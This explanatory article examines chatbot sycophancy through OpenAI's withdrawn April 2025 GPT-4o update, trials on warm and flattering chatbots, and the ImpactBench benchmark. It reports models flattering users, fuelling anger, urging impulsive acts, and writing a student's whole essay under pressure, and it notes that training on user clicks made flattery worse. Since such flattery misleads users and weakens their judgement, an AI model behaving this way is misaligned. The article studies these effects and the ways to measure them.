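
Flattery may not have caused all of the difference. The experiments had no neutral model, so the critical one may have increased people's willingness to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of 1,099 people, compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic model did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

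In the third experiment, nobody knew who was at fault either, and someone who apologises too readily might benefit from hearing that they did nothing wrong. For the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdicts indicate who was at fault, at least if those verdicts were fair, but participants had no real friendship at stake.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

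The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. This early assessment doesn't separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

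Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, gave the update to a small group of users, and compared their clicks, choices and usage with those of other users. Both checks looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

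Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as pointing out that the company's specification for its models has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had therefore already decided that sycophancy was bad for users, but did not check for it before releasing the update.

The episode shows that users can react favourably to a model with a serious fault. It doesn't show that users in general wanted the flattery. OpenAI used their feedback to identify the problem in the two days after release, when far more people were using the model. A small test can easily miss a fault that appears mainly in certain conversations, such as those with users who are already angry.

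OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would also block a release over behaviour such as sycophancy, even when users' reactions were positive.

### Effects over several weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer trial with 1,364 US adults. Some talked 12 times over three weeks to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the rest used no chatbot as part of the study. The topics included ending a friendship and neglecting sleep, which the researchers chose because uncritical support could do harm.

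People who used the sycophantic version found it more helpful and felt better after conversations than those who used the neutral one. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. However, they were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They spent just as much time with other people, and their general mood was no better or worse. The researchers suggest that an endlessly understanding chatbot makes friends and family seem less understanding by comparison.

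The difference in social satisfaction is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure rather than one of the trial's main outcomes. The comparison is also between two chatbots, so it doesn't show that people would be more satisfied with no chatbot.

In another trial, people's enjoyment of a warm chatbot faded. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made Meta's Llama-3.1-70B warmer or colder to varying degrees by adjusting its internal activity. About 2,000 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, and people never found the warmer versions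 more helpful.

People nevertheless became more attached to the warmer versions. Their sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher on average, and it increased over the month, though mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "liking" from "wanting". If they are right, a user's return to a chatbot is good evidence that the user wants to use it, but not that they enjoy it as much as before or benefit from it.

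Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI studied loneliness and dependence more directly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the questionnaires, which covered loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use.

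The first version of the study reported that people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. But the voice modes had led people to spend more time with it, so the adjustment undid some of the benefit of random assignment. The revised version reports no significant effects of mode or topic.

People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent, even after the researchers accounted for how participants felt at the start. Heavy use may have caused this, but someone who went through a break-up during the study might also have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

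The trial also had no group without a chatbot, which makes its overall trends hard to interpret. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), which describes a six-week trial of a well-being app for US college students, distinguishes improving well-being from preventing its decline. A student whose mood stays the same through a stressful term may have benefited, but only a comparison with students who didn't use the app can show this.

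### ImpactBench

Trials like these take too long to repeat for every new model. ImpactBench, which MIT and several partners released in October 2026, instead tests whether models behave in ways that experts expect to help or harm people. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) drew 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks and similar sources. Of these, 460 measure desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to examine their own reasoning, and 349 measure undesirable behaviour, such as claiming to understand the user better than anyone else does.

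Each of the 809 metrics has three scenarios, and each scenario has a teenage and an adult version. A simulated user discusses every version with each of ten models for up to six turns, which makes 48,540 conversations. The simulated user has hidden instructions to provoke a failure, for example by demanding a direct answer when the model asks a question back. A language model then reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred.

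The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. Scores varied much more across models for avoiding harmful behaviour (29.8% to 68.4%) than for showing desirable behaviour (59.2% to 75.1%).

Models did worst on learning, where they showed the desirable behaviour in 45.9% of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and outline for a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in". A real student might have been delighted, and the conversation would have counted as a success on a satisfaction benchmark.

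ImpactBench measures models' behaviour rather than their effects on people, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge. A model may pass every test on learning without helping anyone learn. The benchmark's failure rates come from conversations designed to cause failures, so they don't measure how often the same behaviour happens in ordinary use.

Another weakness is that the automated judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested. Luna came second on both kinds of metric, behind GPT-5.6 Terra from the same family. Automated judges sometimes favour models from their own family, so it would be worth having another company's model score the same conversations.

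The judge agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But only four metrics had enough overlapping reviews to compare the experts with each other. On those, two experts gave the same verdict 44.4% to 73.3% of the time, depending on the metric.

The benchmark's website, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, presents the results as a "nutrition label" with letter grades. The label grades the harms a model avoids separately from the good it promotes, so a parent can see when a model is careful with facts but poor at teaching. The "overall impact" grade is easier to misread, because its name suggests a measured effect on people.

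### Who decides what is good for users

In another ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help them choose between a stable job and a better one in a more expensive city. The model went through the considerations, but the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer. The model replied, "Turn down this offer." The benchmark counted this as a failure because the model had made the decision for the user.

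A real user might reasonably object to that verdict. They had heard the considerations and asked for an opinion, as people often ask a friend. Refusing to give one would put the developer's idea of independence ahead of an adult's clear request. That is paternalistic, and it may not help, since someone who can't get a straight answer may ask a less careful chatbot.

The objection is strongest when people know what they are giving up. Someone who asks for a birthday poem knows that they won't learn to write poetry, and probably doesn't mind. Flattery is different because people often don't recognise it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study frequently described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They thought they were getting honest advice, so they had not chosen to give it up for comfort.

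Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their versions without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them. People who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Some of them may have wanted sympathy, which is a legitimate preference. Repeating the choice with honest labels would show how many people still pick the version designed to agree with them.

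Experts are not obviously better judges than users. ImpactBench's outside reviewers judged the example conversations adequate tests of their metrics in only 20 of 33 assessments, and were mostly unsure about the rest. HUMAINE's voters rewarded effective answers more than flattering ones. It therefore seems sensible to trust users' judgement by default, and to overrule it mainly when there is evidence of a particular harm they couldn't see when they gave their ratings.

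### Three remedies

The easiest remedy is to correct for flattery statistically, using votes researchers already have, much as Chatbot Arena corrects for length and formatting. This correction would barely change HUMAINE's ranking, but it could be more useful in training, where developers could remove flattery's effect on the reward. However, software would have to distinguish flattery from deserved praise. A correction that treats them alike would discourage a model from congratulating someone who has just solved a hard problem.

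Researchers can also ask users again later. This would have helped in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where a warm model's lasting appeal was much weaker than first impressions suggested, but it would have backfired in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, where people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic model. It would be better to ask users later about the consequences of the advice. Someone who sent an angry email to their boss because a chatbot encouraged it will know more about the quality of that advice a week later, though not what would have happened if they had waited.

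The most informative remedy is to report experience and outcomes side by side. A benchmark of tutoring models, for example, could publish students' ratings next to their marks on a test taken without the model. Combining the two into one score would hide the most important case, where students rate a tutor highly but learn little from it.

Measuring outcomes, however, takes many people and several weeks. A study needs about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction. Comparing ten models would take about 3,900 people for three weeks, and some of the models might be out of date before the results were ready.

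It may be more practical to run trials on behaviours than on models. Kirk and colleagues varied the warmth of a single model, and Ibrahim and colleagues varied how readily a model agreed with its users. Their findings could remain useful after those models are obsolete. Benchmark developers could then measure how much of each behaviour a new model shows and publish the results next to its users' ratings.
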